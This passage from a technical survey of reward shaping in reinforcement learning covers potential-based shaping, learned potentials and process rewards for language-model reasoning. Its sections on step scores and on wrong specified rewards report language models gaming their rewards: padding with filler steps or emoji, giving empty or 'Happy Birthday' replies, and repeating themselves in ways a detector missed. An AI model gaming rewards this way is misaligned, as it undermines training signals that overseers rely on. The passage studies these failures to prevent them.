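The advice in the last row depended on the action, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover that result, although Gupta and colleagues present it as a failure of potential-based shaping. Using advice directly as a potential tends to penalise the recommended action, which would explain why this learner failed with good advice and got a perfect score with bad advice.

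If the outer step could find the best φ exactly, the result would be at least as good as training on the task reward alone, because ignoring the shaping reward is one of the options. BARFI's penalty on the discount factor could weaken this guarantee slightly. Real methods take small steps based on noisy estimates, so they can stop at a worse solution. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the problem has a definite answer only if the learned reward has a single best policy or all its best policies have the same task return. In the two-action example, a and b tie at z = 0.4, and the task return is 1 or 0.8 depending on which one the learner picks.

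### A gap in the published methods

Bahrpeyma's 2026 review classifies 21 methods that add a changing shaping reward to the task reward. Six, including those of Hu and Gupta, adjust the shaping reward according to measured task performance. Another six use a shaping reward whose form, at least, preserves the optimal policies exactly, but none of the 21 methods does both.

He describes this as a property of the methods he reviewed, not as proof that the combination is impossible. A method could do both if its outer step adjusted a potential instead of a free-form reward. If the potential stays fixed during each inner training run and is zero in terminal states, the 1999 theorem applies to every run. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya's 2008 evolutionary search, which is not among the 21 methods, would have done this if it had not also changed the discount factor.

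Gupta and colleagues' result suggests one reason researchers haven't pursued this. If a potential doesn't affect a learner's average update, adjusting the potential will barely change the policy that the learner reaches, so the outer step can do little to improve that policy. The outer step would have more effect with learners that use value estimates.

### Rewards from ranked episodes

*Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) presents SORS, which ranks past episodes by task return. It trains a reward network on pairs of these episodes so that the one with the higher task return also gets the higher total from the network. If the network gives two episodes totals of 2 and 1, the training formula converts them into a 73% probability that the first is better. Training raises this probability if the first earned more task reward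 and lowers it otherwise. The agent learns its policy from the network's rewards alone, and the network trains on the growing collection of episodes after every 1,000 steps. The adaptive potential function APF also learns from ranked episodes but, unlike SORS, keeps the potential form.

Memarian and colleagues considered using their learned reward as a potential but decided against it because a potential acts like a starting value, whose effect can be "learned away". A reward that replaces the task reward has a lasting effect, but any errors in it also have lasting effects.

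They proved that the best policies stay the same if the environment is deterministic and the learned reward ranks all possible trajectories in the same order as the task reward.

The argument fails when outcomes are random, because preserving their order does not preserve the size of the differences between them. Suppose action a always earns 1, while b earns 3 or 0 with equal probability. Action b is better, with an average of 1.5. A learned reward of 1 for a, and 1.2 or 0 for b, keeps the three outcomes in order but lowers b's average to 0.6, so a now appears better.

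The ordering condition is also very strict, because trajectories that tie under the task reward must still tie under the learned one. In a task that gives 1 at a goal and nothing elsewhere, all paths that have not reached the goal tie at 0. Single steps count as paths, so every step short of the goal must earn the same learned reward, c. Two such steps in a row earn c + γc, which must also equal c, so c must be 0. The learned reward is then as sparse as the original and gives no extra guidance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for preserving the best policies, since potential-based shaping violates it and still preserves them.

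Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not strictly meet the conditions. In practice, SORS relies on experience to correct flaws in the learned reward, which can happen only after the agent has exploited them. Episodes that exploit a flaw earn little task reward and rank low, so the next round of training should reduce the learned reward for them.

The experiments with SORS used six simulated robots that received their usual rewards in a lump every 20 steps. In all six tasks, SORS learned faster than the same algorithm trained on the delayed rewards. In five of them it learned about as fast as an agent that received the original rewards at every step, and on Swimmer it reached a better policy. Each result averages five runs.

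### Scores for reasoning steps

Training a language model to solve mathematics problems raises the same issues. The task reward is usually 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 if not. This gives little information about which part of a long solution was wrong, so researchers also train a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step. Human labels for steps are expensive, so a common substitute is to have a model finish a partial solution several times and count how often it gets the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the partial solution scores 0.75. This score is an estimate of V, learned from final outcomes.

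Adding up such scores rewards longer responses. Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of solving a problem before it starts, and two useful steps raise this to 0.7 and then 0.9. It could then answer immediately or first write two filler steps that leave its chances unchanged. The last column below uses the score as a potential instead, with γ = 1 and a potential of 0 once the response ends.

| Solution | Scores | Sum of scores | Sum of changes in score |
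|---|---|---|---|
| Two useful steps | 0.7, 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.5 |
| Two useful and two filler steps | 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.5 |

When the scores are summed, the padded solution earns 3.4 even if its final answer is wrong, while the short solution earns only 2.6 with a right answer, including 1 from the checker. Summing the changes in score instead gives −0.5 for both solutions, so padding adds no reward.

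Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found this kind of padding when they added summed step scores to the checker's reward. The model wrote more and more short steps, some just a single word or an emoji. Their process reward model gave many of these low positive scores, such as 0.12 for the step "ready", but the scores added up to about 146 in one solution, when a correct answer was worth 1. Accuracy was lower than with the checker alone. They confirmed the cause by adding nonsense steps to correct solutions, which raised the total score.

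One of their remedies, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so no step can add reward. The other, Delta, uses the differences between adjacent steps' scores. Both put an upper limit on a solution's total reward and made training more stable. But this is weaker than policy invariance, because Clip, for example, can still favour a solution with fewer doubtful steps over a correct one with more.

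*Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends rewarding each step by the change in the likelihood of a correct answer, as estimated with a separate model called the prover. If the prover stays fixed, its success rate can serve as a fixed potential. If the last change is calculated using the actual outcome (1 or 0) as the final value, instead of a potential of zero, the changes add up to the outcome minus the prover's initial chance of success. Adding this sum to the checker's reward counts the outcome twice and subtracts a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

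### Other ways to stop padding

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found a different failure with a process reward model trained on human labels. The reward model scored planning steps higher than the calculations that followed, so the language model learned to plan without solving the problem. Training on summed scores collapsed by step 25. By step 80, the language model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

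Their alternative sets a solution's value to its lowest step score, which extra steps can't raise. Training this way reached an average of 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on the checker's reward alone, and took about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. The model eventually exploited this reward too. At about training step 270, its process reward kept rising while its answers got worse. It had begun to produce empty replies or irrelevant ones such as "Happy Birthday", which the process reward model marked as free of errors.

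Using the checker on a tenth of the problems made training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Almost all of the lead over using the checker alone comes from one benchmark, AMC23. On the other four, the average is 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for the checker alone. All figures are for the best checkpoint saved during training.

Another remedy is to phase out the step rewards. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent whose step rewards kept rising after update 30 while its outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before producing a result. Reducing the weight of the step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. The agent then scored 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained on outcomes alone, so the step rewards brought little lasting benefit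 there.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns similarly about reward functions written by language models. A bonus on every step can make it worthwhile to prolong an episode. Giving the bonus only once per milestone stops it from accumulating, but it can still change which trajectory is best.

### What recent papers claim for the potential form

Several papers from 2026 use a change in score as a reward and cite the 1999 theorem, but some limit what they claim from it. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats potential-based shaping as a model for a good step reward and claims no formal guarantee from it. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends training the potential in advance and keeping it fixed, because the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply if the potential changes along with the policy.

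*TACO* (2026) tests whether a model can answer correctly before and after it uses a tool, and rewards the change. The paper calls the theorem a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end guarantee, partly because the method applies the reward to whole responses. It trains with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to the same question and compares their rewards. A potential that ends at zero would subtract the same number, Φ(question), from every response's total, so the comparison would not change. For shaping to make a difference here, the trainer must either credit steps separately or give up the guarantee by leaving part of the potential uncancelled.

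*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) argues in its appendix for policy invariance in a case where the potential does not cancel. The method rewards changes in a reasoning-quality score, and these add up to the score of the finished response, which amounts to a bonus at the end. If two responses are equally correct, the one with the higher reasoning score now gets more total reward, although the task reward is the same for both.

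*SHAPE* (2026) gives up invariance on purpose, because the original reward ignores how much computation the model uses. It multiplies the potential after each segment of reasoning by a discount factor that shrinks as the segment gets longer. If the potential stays at 0.8 and the discount factor is 0.95, the segment receives a penalty of 0.04. At a potential of 0.2 the penalty is only 0.01, so the model can explore with little penalty while it is unsure of the answer. The discount adds something the designers want to the specification, whereas padding is an accidental result of the reward formula.

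### Spreading a final score over the response

Many language models train on the score of a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a complete response. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) divide this score among the response's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token's share is its attention weight, a measure of how much the reward model drew on that token. If a response scores 0.8 and its four tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, they receive 0.08, 0.40, 0.08 and 0.24. The method needs almost no extra computation, and Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training.

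They present this as potential-based shaping, where the potential is the share of the score handed out so far. Bahrpeyma accepts the result as exact. But this potential ends at the full score instead of zero, and it depends on tokens the model has not yet written. The shares for each response do add up to its original score, so the response with the highest score still has the highest total.

This isn't enough for a learner that credits each token only with the rewards that follow it, as common algorithms do. Suppose a model has written half a response and can finish it in two ways. One finish gives a score of 0.8, with half of the attention on the new tokens, so they receive 0.40. The other gives a score of 0.7, with 90% of the attention on the new tokens, so they receive 0.63. Training therefore favours the second finish, although the whole response is worse. The first finish also raises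 the reward for the earlier tokens, but the learner doesn't credit the new tokens for that. This is why PBIM and GRM require that bonuses not depend on later actions. Keeping most of the score at the end of the response reduces the problem, and Chan and colleagues' method has a setting for this.

*SCAR* (2025) objects that attention weights are only a rough guide to importance. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the score among the pieces of text. Each piece receives its average contribution to the score across different combinations of the pieces. This division is more principled, but a piece's share still depends on the text that comes after it.

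### When the specified reward is wrong

Padding distorts the specified reward because it raises the model's training reward while lowering its score from the checker. A correct potential prevents this, but it can't help when the checker itself rewards the wrong thing, because policy invariance then preserves the policies that exploit the checker.

Both problems occurred in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. When the model wrote "Happy Birthday", its process reward rose while the checker's reward fell, so the process reward was at fault. In another run, which combined the checker with doubled process rewards, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that the checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Potential-based shaping would have left these unwanted responses just as rewarding, because the checker itself gave them full reward.

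The other methods here have the same limit. Hu and Gupta's outer steps raise the task return, and SORS ranks episodes by it, so all of them depend on the task reward being correct. Chan and colleagues' method relies on a reward model that only approximates what people want. If such a reward is wrong, a better learning method may just help the agent exploit the errors sooner.

Measuring the task return can reveal a distorted training reward, but finding a fault in the task reward itself takes separate evidence, such as people reading the responses. Such a fault can also be hard to fix. When Cheng and colleagues withheld reward from correct answers that their repetition detector flagged, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

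## When a learned potential speeds up learning and when it slows it

Policy invariance means that shaping doesn't change which policies are best, but shaping can still change how soon an agent finds one. In the three-cell corridor, suppose we set Φ to −V\* instead of V\*. Walking straight to the goal is still the best policy, but the agent now earns 0.171 for stepping back from s1 and 0.19 for stepping back from s2. Forward steps earn nothing until the last one, which earns 2, so an agent that has not yet reached the goal learns to step back.

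Hounwanou and colleagues prove only that their potential keeps the right policies optimal, and they leave the speed of learning to later experiments. To predict whether a potential will speed up learning, we need an account of what makes a task slow to learn.

### A shorter wait for informative reward

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, attribute slow learning to the delay between an action and reliable evidence about how good it was. They define the reward horizon as the number of steps H that an agent must look ahead to identify the best next action. The rewards within those H steps must favour that action clearly enough to stand out from chance variation. In a corridor of a hundred cells with a reward only at the end, the horizon at the start is 100. With Φ = V\* it is 1, because a wrong step immediately earns less reward than the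 right one.

Their algorithm tries every plan of H actions from a state, where H is the horizon, until it can pick the best first action with confidence. It then fixes that action and moves on. With two actions and no randomness, there are 2 plans when H is 1, 1,024 when H is 10 and about a million when H is 20, so learning time grows exponentially with H. It also depends on how many states a near-optimal policy is likely to visit, not on the total number of states.

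An ordinary Q-learner doesn't search through plans, so Laud and DeJong tested one separately on a simulated two-legged walker. Each episode lasted about 30 actions, and the aim was to walk as far as possible. They took a shaping reward that already worked well and varied only its timing, delivering its average after every 1, 5 or 15 actions.

| Shaping reward paid | Episodes until the average distance reached 11 metres |
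|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

The result supports the researchers' theory, although they took the shaping reward from their earlier design. The experiment doesn't show whether a learned potential can give feedback as promptly.

A learned potential shortens the horizon only if it changes in the right direction within a few steps. In the hundred-cell corridor, SARSA-RS with 20 positions per coarse cell would cut the horizon from 100 to about 20, because the useful shaping reward comes at the borders between coarse cells. The potential in BSRS doesn't give the agent information about reward any earlier, so BSRS's gains on Atari need another explanation.

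### Less territory to explore

An agent that knows nothing about where the reward is may have to visit every state, however systematically it explores. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind BARFI, show in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* how a rough guess Ṽ at the optimal values can let it skip some states. They assume that, for some β ≥ 1, V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state, so βṼ is an upper bound on V\*.

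They add the guess to UCBVI, an algorithm that plans with a learned model and gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. Their version scales the bonus by the guess and caps each state's estimated value at the ceiling. Suppose an agent at a junction could get 0.8 by going left, and the guess for the passage on the right is 0.3. If β is 1.5, the ceiling for the passage is 0.45, so the agent gives up on it after a few tries and never explores what lies beyond. If β is 3, the ceiling is 0.9, so the agent has to explore further.

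Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the total reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. The part of the bound that grows fastest with the number of episodes depends only on the states that the agent can't use the guess to rule out.

In the maze experiments, the guess for each state was its true value multiplied by a random factor. The guess helped most in a corridor where the agent started in the middle and the goal was at one end, because the agent could ignore the other half. It helped less when the agent started at the end opposite the goal, because there was no part of the corridor to ignore. An inaccurate guess did little harm in an open grid unless the errors were very large, but it slowed learning considerably in corridors, where the agent couldn't walk around a badly estimated state.

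These results don't transfer directly to learned potentials, because the algorithm uses Ṽ in bonuses and ceilings rather than in a shaping reward. The ceiling also has to be valid from the start. The values in SARSA-RS begin at zero, and multiplying them by β still gives zero, which is too low a ceiling for a positive V\*. An agent that used them this way would cap all its value estimates at zero and rule out even the goal, whereas the same zeros in a shaping reward have no effect.

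### Adding a constant to the potential

Suppose we add a constant c to the potential of every state except the terminal ones. On an ordinary step, the shaping reward becomes

F′ = γ(Φ(s′) + c) − (Φ(s) + c) = F − c(1 − γ).

On the last step of an episode the terminal potential stays at 0, so F′ = F − c. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the agent loses 0.01 on each earlier step and 1 on the last. The discounted losses add up to c in every completed episode of any length, so the constant doesn't change the ranking of policies. It also doesn't change which non-terminal states have higher potential.

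It can still decide whether the agent learns anything. Müller and Kudenko explain why in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If every entry in the Q-table starts at Q₀, the first update raises an action's entry when

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

and lowers it when the left side is smaller. An agent that picks the highest entry then repeats the actions it has raised and avoids those it has lowered. Good guidance puts steps towards better states above this threshold and other steps below it. A badly chosen constant puts nearly all steps on the same side.

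They recommend a shift that works out to c = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀, where r is the usual task reward per step. By the equivalence Wiewiora proved for fixed potentials, this is like discarding Q₀ and initializing the Q-table to Φ plus the value of receiving r forever.

The first test was a square grid in which the agent had to reach the opposite corner within 250 steps. The potential came from the exact distance to the goal, and Q₀ was −1, 0 or 1. When the goal gave the only reward, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 training steps only if the constant matched Q₀, even though the potential pointed to the goal from every cell.

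In a second version, each step gave a reward of −1, and with γ = 0.95 the recommended constant for Q₀ = 0 was −20. Again only the matching constant worked, but with it agents learned quickly in some of the five runs and not at all in others. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero wherever the time limit cut an episode off, so agents received a large positive shaping reward when time ran out. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had stopped. Keeping the last state's potential and value at the time limit would remove this incentive.

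They also trained a DQN on two control tasks, with ten runs per setting and γ = 0.99. Cart Pole gives a reward of 1 per step until the pole falls, and the potential was higher when the pole was more upright. Shaping helped when the constant was zero or positive, but negative constants left scores close to zero, probably because a constant of −100 adds 100 to the reward for dropping the pole. In Mountain Car, each step gives a reward of −1, and the potential was the car's speed. The agent solved the task reliably only with constants of 0 and −100, and it did best with −100, which is roughly the value the formula gives.

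With a learned potential, the designer doesn't control the constant c. As an agent finds rewards, its value estimates tend to rise across many states at once, which has much the same effect as changing c during training. Müller and Kudenko leave potentials that change during training to future work, since a potential that suited the old Q-values may not suit the new ones. Bahrpeyma also says it is unresolved how the speed at which a shaping reward adapts relates to the learner's stability.

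The size of the potential also affects learning speed. If a state next to a goal worth 1 has a potential of 3, stepping into the goal gives a reward of 1 − 3 = −2, which penalizes the agent for its first success. For this reason, the method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* limits the learned potential to 0.9 when the goal is worth 1.

Very smooth potentials can also penalise progress. With γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 0.5 to 0.504 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.504 − 0.5, or about −0.001. From 0.5, the potential has to rise by more than about 0.005 in one step for the shaping reward to be positive. A network that assigns similar potentials to successive positions of a robot arm could easily produce smaller rises than that. Müller and Kudenko address this by making the potential grow exponentially, so that the required improvement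 on the original scale is the same in every state.

### Navigation with a limited view

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the choice of potential matters with everything else held fixed. Their agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid to the opposite corner. A line of wall or lava with a single opening blocked the way, and stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. The map changed every episode. The agent had no memory and saw only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around it.

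They trained it with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy network using a critic. One potential was the negative straight-line distance to the goal, and another was the negative length of the shortest path around obstacles. They fixed the main comparisons and statistical tests in advance and ran each condition ten times for 3 million steps. The table shows the average success rate at the end of training.

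| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 76% | 61% | 93% |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 71% | 71% | 89% |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 96% | 93% | 68% |

With lava, the shortest-path potential also sped up learning for both view sizes, though the effect was barely significant for the larger view (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference with lava, and it slowed learning with a wall and the smaller view. A bonus that rewarded agents for reducing their straight-line distance to the goal but didn't penalize them for increasing it failed in all 20 runs, because the agents moved in loops.

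The shortest-path potential helped where the unshaped agent had trouble exploring. In the lava task with the larger view, the unshaped agent never crossed the line in 88% of its timeouts. With a wall and the larger view, the unshaped agent already succeeded every time, so shaping had little left to improve.

Both potentials were negative everywhere except at endings, where they were zero, so stepping into lava earned a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gave 0.5 for entering the lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards total the same whether the agent ends in lava or at the goal, but an untrained agent responds to the immediate reward. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping.

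The 68% in the last row has no such explanation. Three of the ten runs never learned, and their agents moved in loops until time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the constant was the cause, since a negative potential gives a small reward on every step, even for standing still. They added 1 to the potential, which turned this reward into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed. One remaining possibility is that the critic couldn't predict shaping rewards that depended on a position that wasn't in its input. Another is that the program rescaled rewards during training.

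Khabibullaev and Dandekar designed these potentials, computed them from the full map and kept the formula fixed throughout training. The study therefore does not show whether an agent could have learned such a potential in time to benefit from it. The warning about obstacles still applies to learned potentials, because a coarse cell that spans a wall misleads an agent just as a straight-line distance does.

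The lava problem applies only partly to learned potentials. The task reward in that environment is never negative, so an accurate value estimate would be positive on the safe cells, and the agent would lose its current potential by entering the lava. The danger returns in tasks where every step has a negative reward and the value estimates are too low. If a state has a potential of −15 but a true value of −10, ending the episode with a task reward of −12 gives the agent an immediate shaped reward of 3.

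### Before and after the first reward

A potential learned only from reward can't help an agent find its first reward. If every episode so far has earned nothing, all the value estimates are still zero and all the episodes tie in any ranking. In a corridor of a hundred cells with the only reward at the far end, an agent that steps left or right at random takes about 10,000 steps on average to reach it, with or without such a potential.

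This problem may not appear in experiments that supply reward early. Memarian and colleagues' simulated robots received their delayed rewards every 20 steps, so there was always something to rank. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) warns that methods which learn a shaping reward entirely from the agent's own experience may fail when rewards are extremely rare, because they don't encourage exploration. Its method, ExploRS, combines the learned reward with exploration bonuses. A potential from an outside source, such as a vision-language model, can also guide the agent before its first success, although Müller and Kudenko's agent still needs an unguided phase to collect images.

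The first few rewards create the opposite problem. Suppose a prize of 1 lies three steps to the left of the start and a prize of 5 lies ten steps to the right. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 0.81 and going right is worth 1.94. An agent that has found only the smaller prize may learn a potential of 0.81 for the start and still have 0 for the cells on the right. The shaping reward is then −0.81 for a step right and 0 for a step left. An unshaped learner would also come to prefer the left, but only after the value of the prize had spread back to the start, so it would have more time to wander.

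*Keeping Your Distance* (2019) reports that shaping often creates new local optima, policies that no small change improves. Its method uses pairs of runs to detect these optima and steer the agent away from them. But the method also rewards progress towards the goal, so someone must specify the goal in advance.

In *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Vo and colleagues (2024) make the shaping reward uncertain while data are scarce. They draw each state's success rate at random from a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and narrows as evidence accumulates. If all rates start equally likely, a state's draws average 0.67 after one success, with a standard deviation of 0.24. After 90 successes and 10 failures, they average 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Before any success, a state with 100 failures would average about 0.01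 and an unvisited one 0.5, so unfamiliar states would tend to get higher draws.

They report faster and more stable learning on tasks with very rare rewards. But they add the sampled rates directly to the reward rather than using the potential-based form, and Bahrpeyma lists no guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

### Trading a shorter horizon for bias

Even with an excellent potential, a learner with γ = 0.99 still tries to predict rewards far into the future. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore lower the learner's discount factor as well. They start from a heuristic h, a guess at V\* that a designer can write or a program can fit to data. For a number λ between 0 and 1, the agent trains with

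reward r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and discount factor λγ.

For a Q-learner, the update target becomes

r + γ[(1 − λ)h(s′) + λ max Q(s′, ·)].

The next state's value is a weighted average of the heuristic, with weight 1 − λ, and the learner's own estimate, with weight λ. At λ = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, and at λ = 0 the agent uses only the next reward and the heuristic.

Cheng and colleagues show that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping with h as the potential, except that the agent learns with a discount factor of λγ while the shaping reward still uses γ. The 1999 theorem requires the same discount factor in both, so its guarantee doesn't apply. Suppose an agent chooses between two states with true values of 1 and 0.8, and the heuristic rates them 0.5 and 0.9. The agent picks the better state only if λ is above two thirds.

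They divide the agent's shortfall in task return into regret, which arises because the agent hasn't fully solved the shorter problem, and bias, which arises because the shorter problem differs from the original. If h is within ε of V\* everywhere, up to an additive constant, the bias is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². The table shows the trade-off for γ = 0.99, using 1/(1 − discount factor) as a rough measure of how many steps the learner looks ahead.

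| λ | Discount factor | Steps ahead | Largest possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.970 | 34 | 9ε |
| 0.95 | 0.941 | 17 | 35ε |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 2 | 2,550ε |

(At λ = 1 the formula gives ε, but the agent then solves the original task, so the true bias is zero.) These are worst cases, and a heuristic can be far from V\* and still help. In a chain of ten states, the values of a random policy led the agent to the best policy at λ = 0.5, while those of a short-sighted policy did not. The short-sighted policy earned more from the starting state, but the random policy's values rose and fell along the chain in the same pattern as V\*. An agent stuck on a mediocre policy may therefore have less useful value estimates than it did when it had learned almost nothing.

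Cheng and colleagues also prefer heuristics that underestimate value to ones that overestimate it, since an agent that relies on h may head for states that h overrates. R-max instead needs an optimistic potential to make it explore.

For four of the simulated robots in their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues saved policies from earlier training runs, collected data with those policies and fitted a network to predict the observed returns. They used this network as h. Every learner in the main comparison first imitated the same data, and λ rose towards 1 during training to remove the bias. Across 30 runs per task, the agents with the heuristic generally learned faster than those without it, although the gain on HalfCheetah was small and the final policy on Swimmer may have been worse.

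The agents did worse than with no shaping when Cheng and colleagues used the same heuristic as an ordinary potential. They suggest that the potential changed the scale of the rewards, to which the learning algorithm is sensitive, and that the learner still had to look just as far ahead. Lowering the discount factor without a heuristic did not help either. On Hopper, the best schedule kept λ near 0.95, and performance fell when λ was above 0.98, which suggests that the shorter horizon contributed to the benefit. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since they tuned the schedule of λ for each task and heuristic but report no similar tuning of the potential's size or constant.

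The method relies on h most at the start of training. This suits a heuristic fitted beforehand, but a potential learned from scratch is least reliable then. If the potential is still zero everywhere, lowering λ only makes the agent short-sighted, so λ would have to stay near 1 until the agent had found enough reward to learn from.
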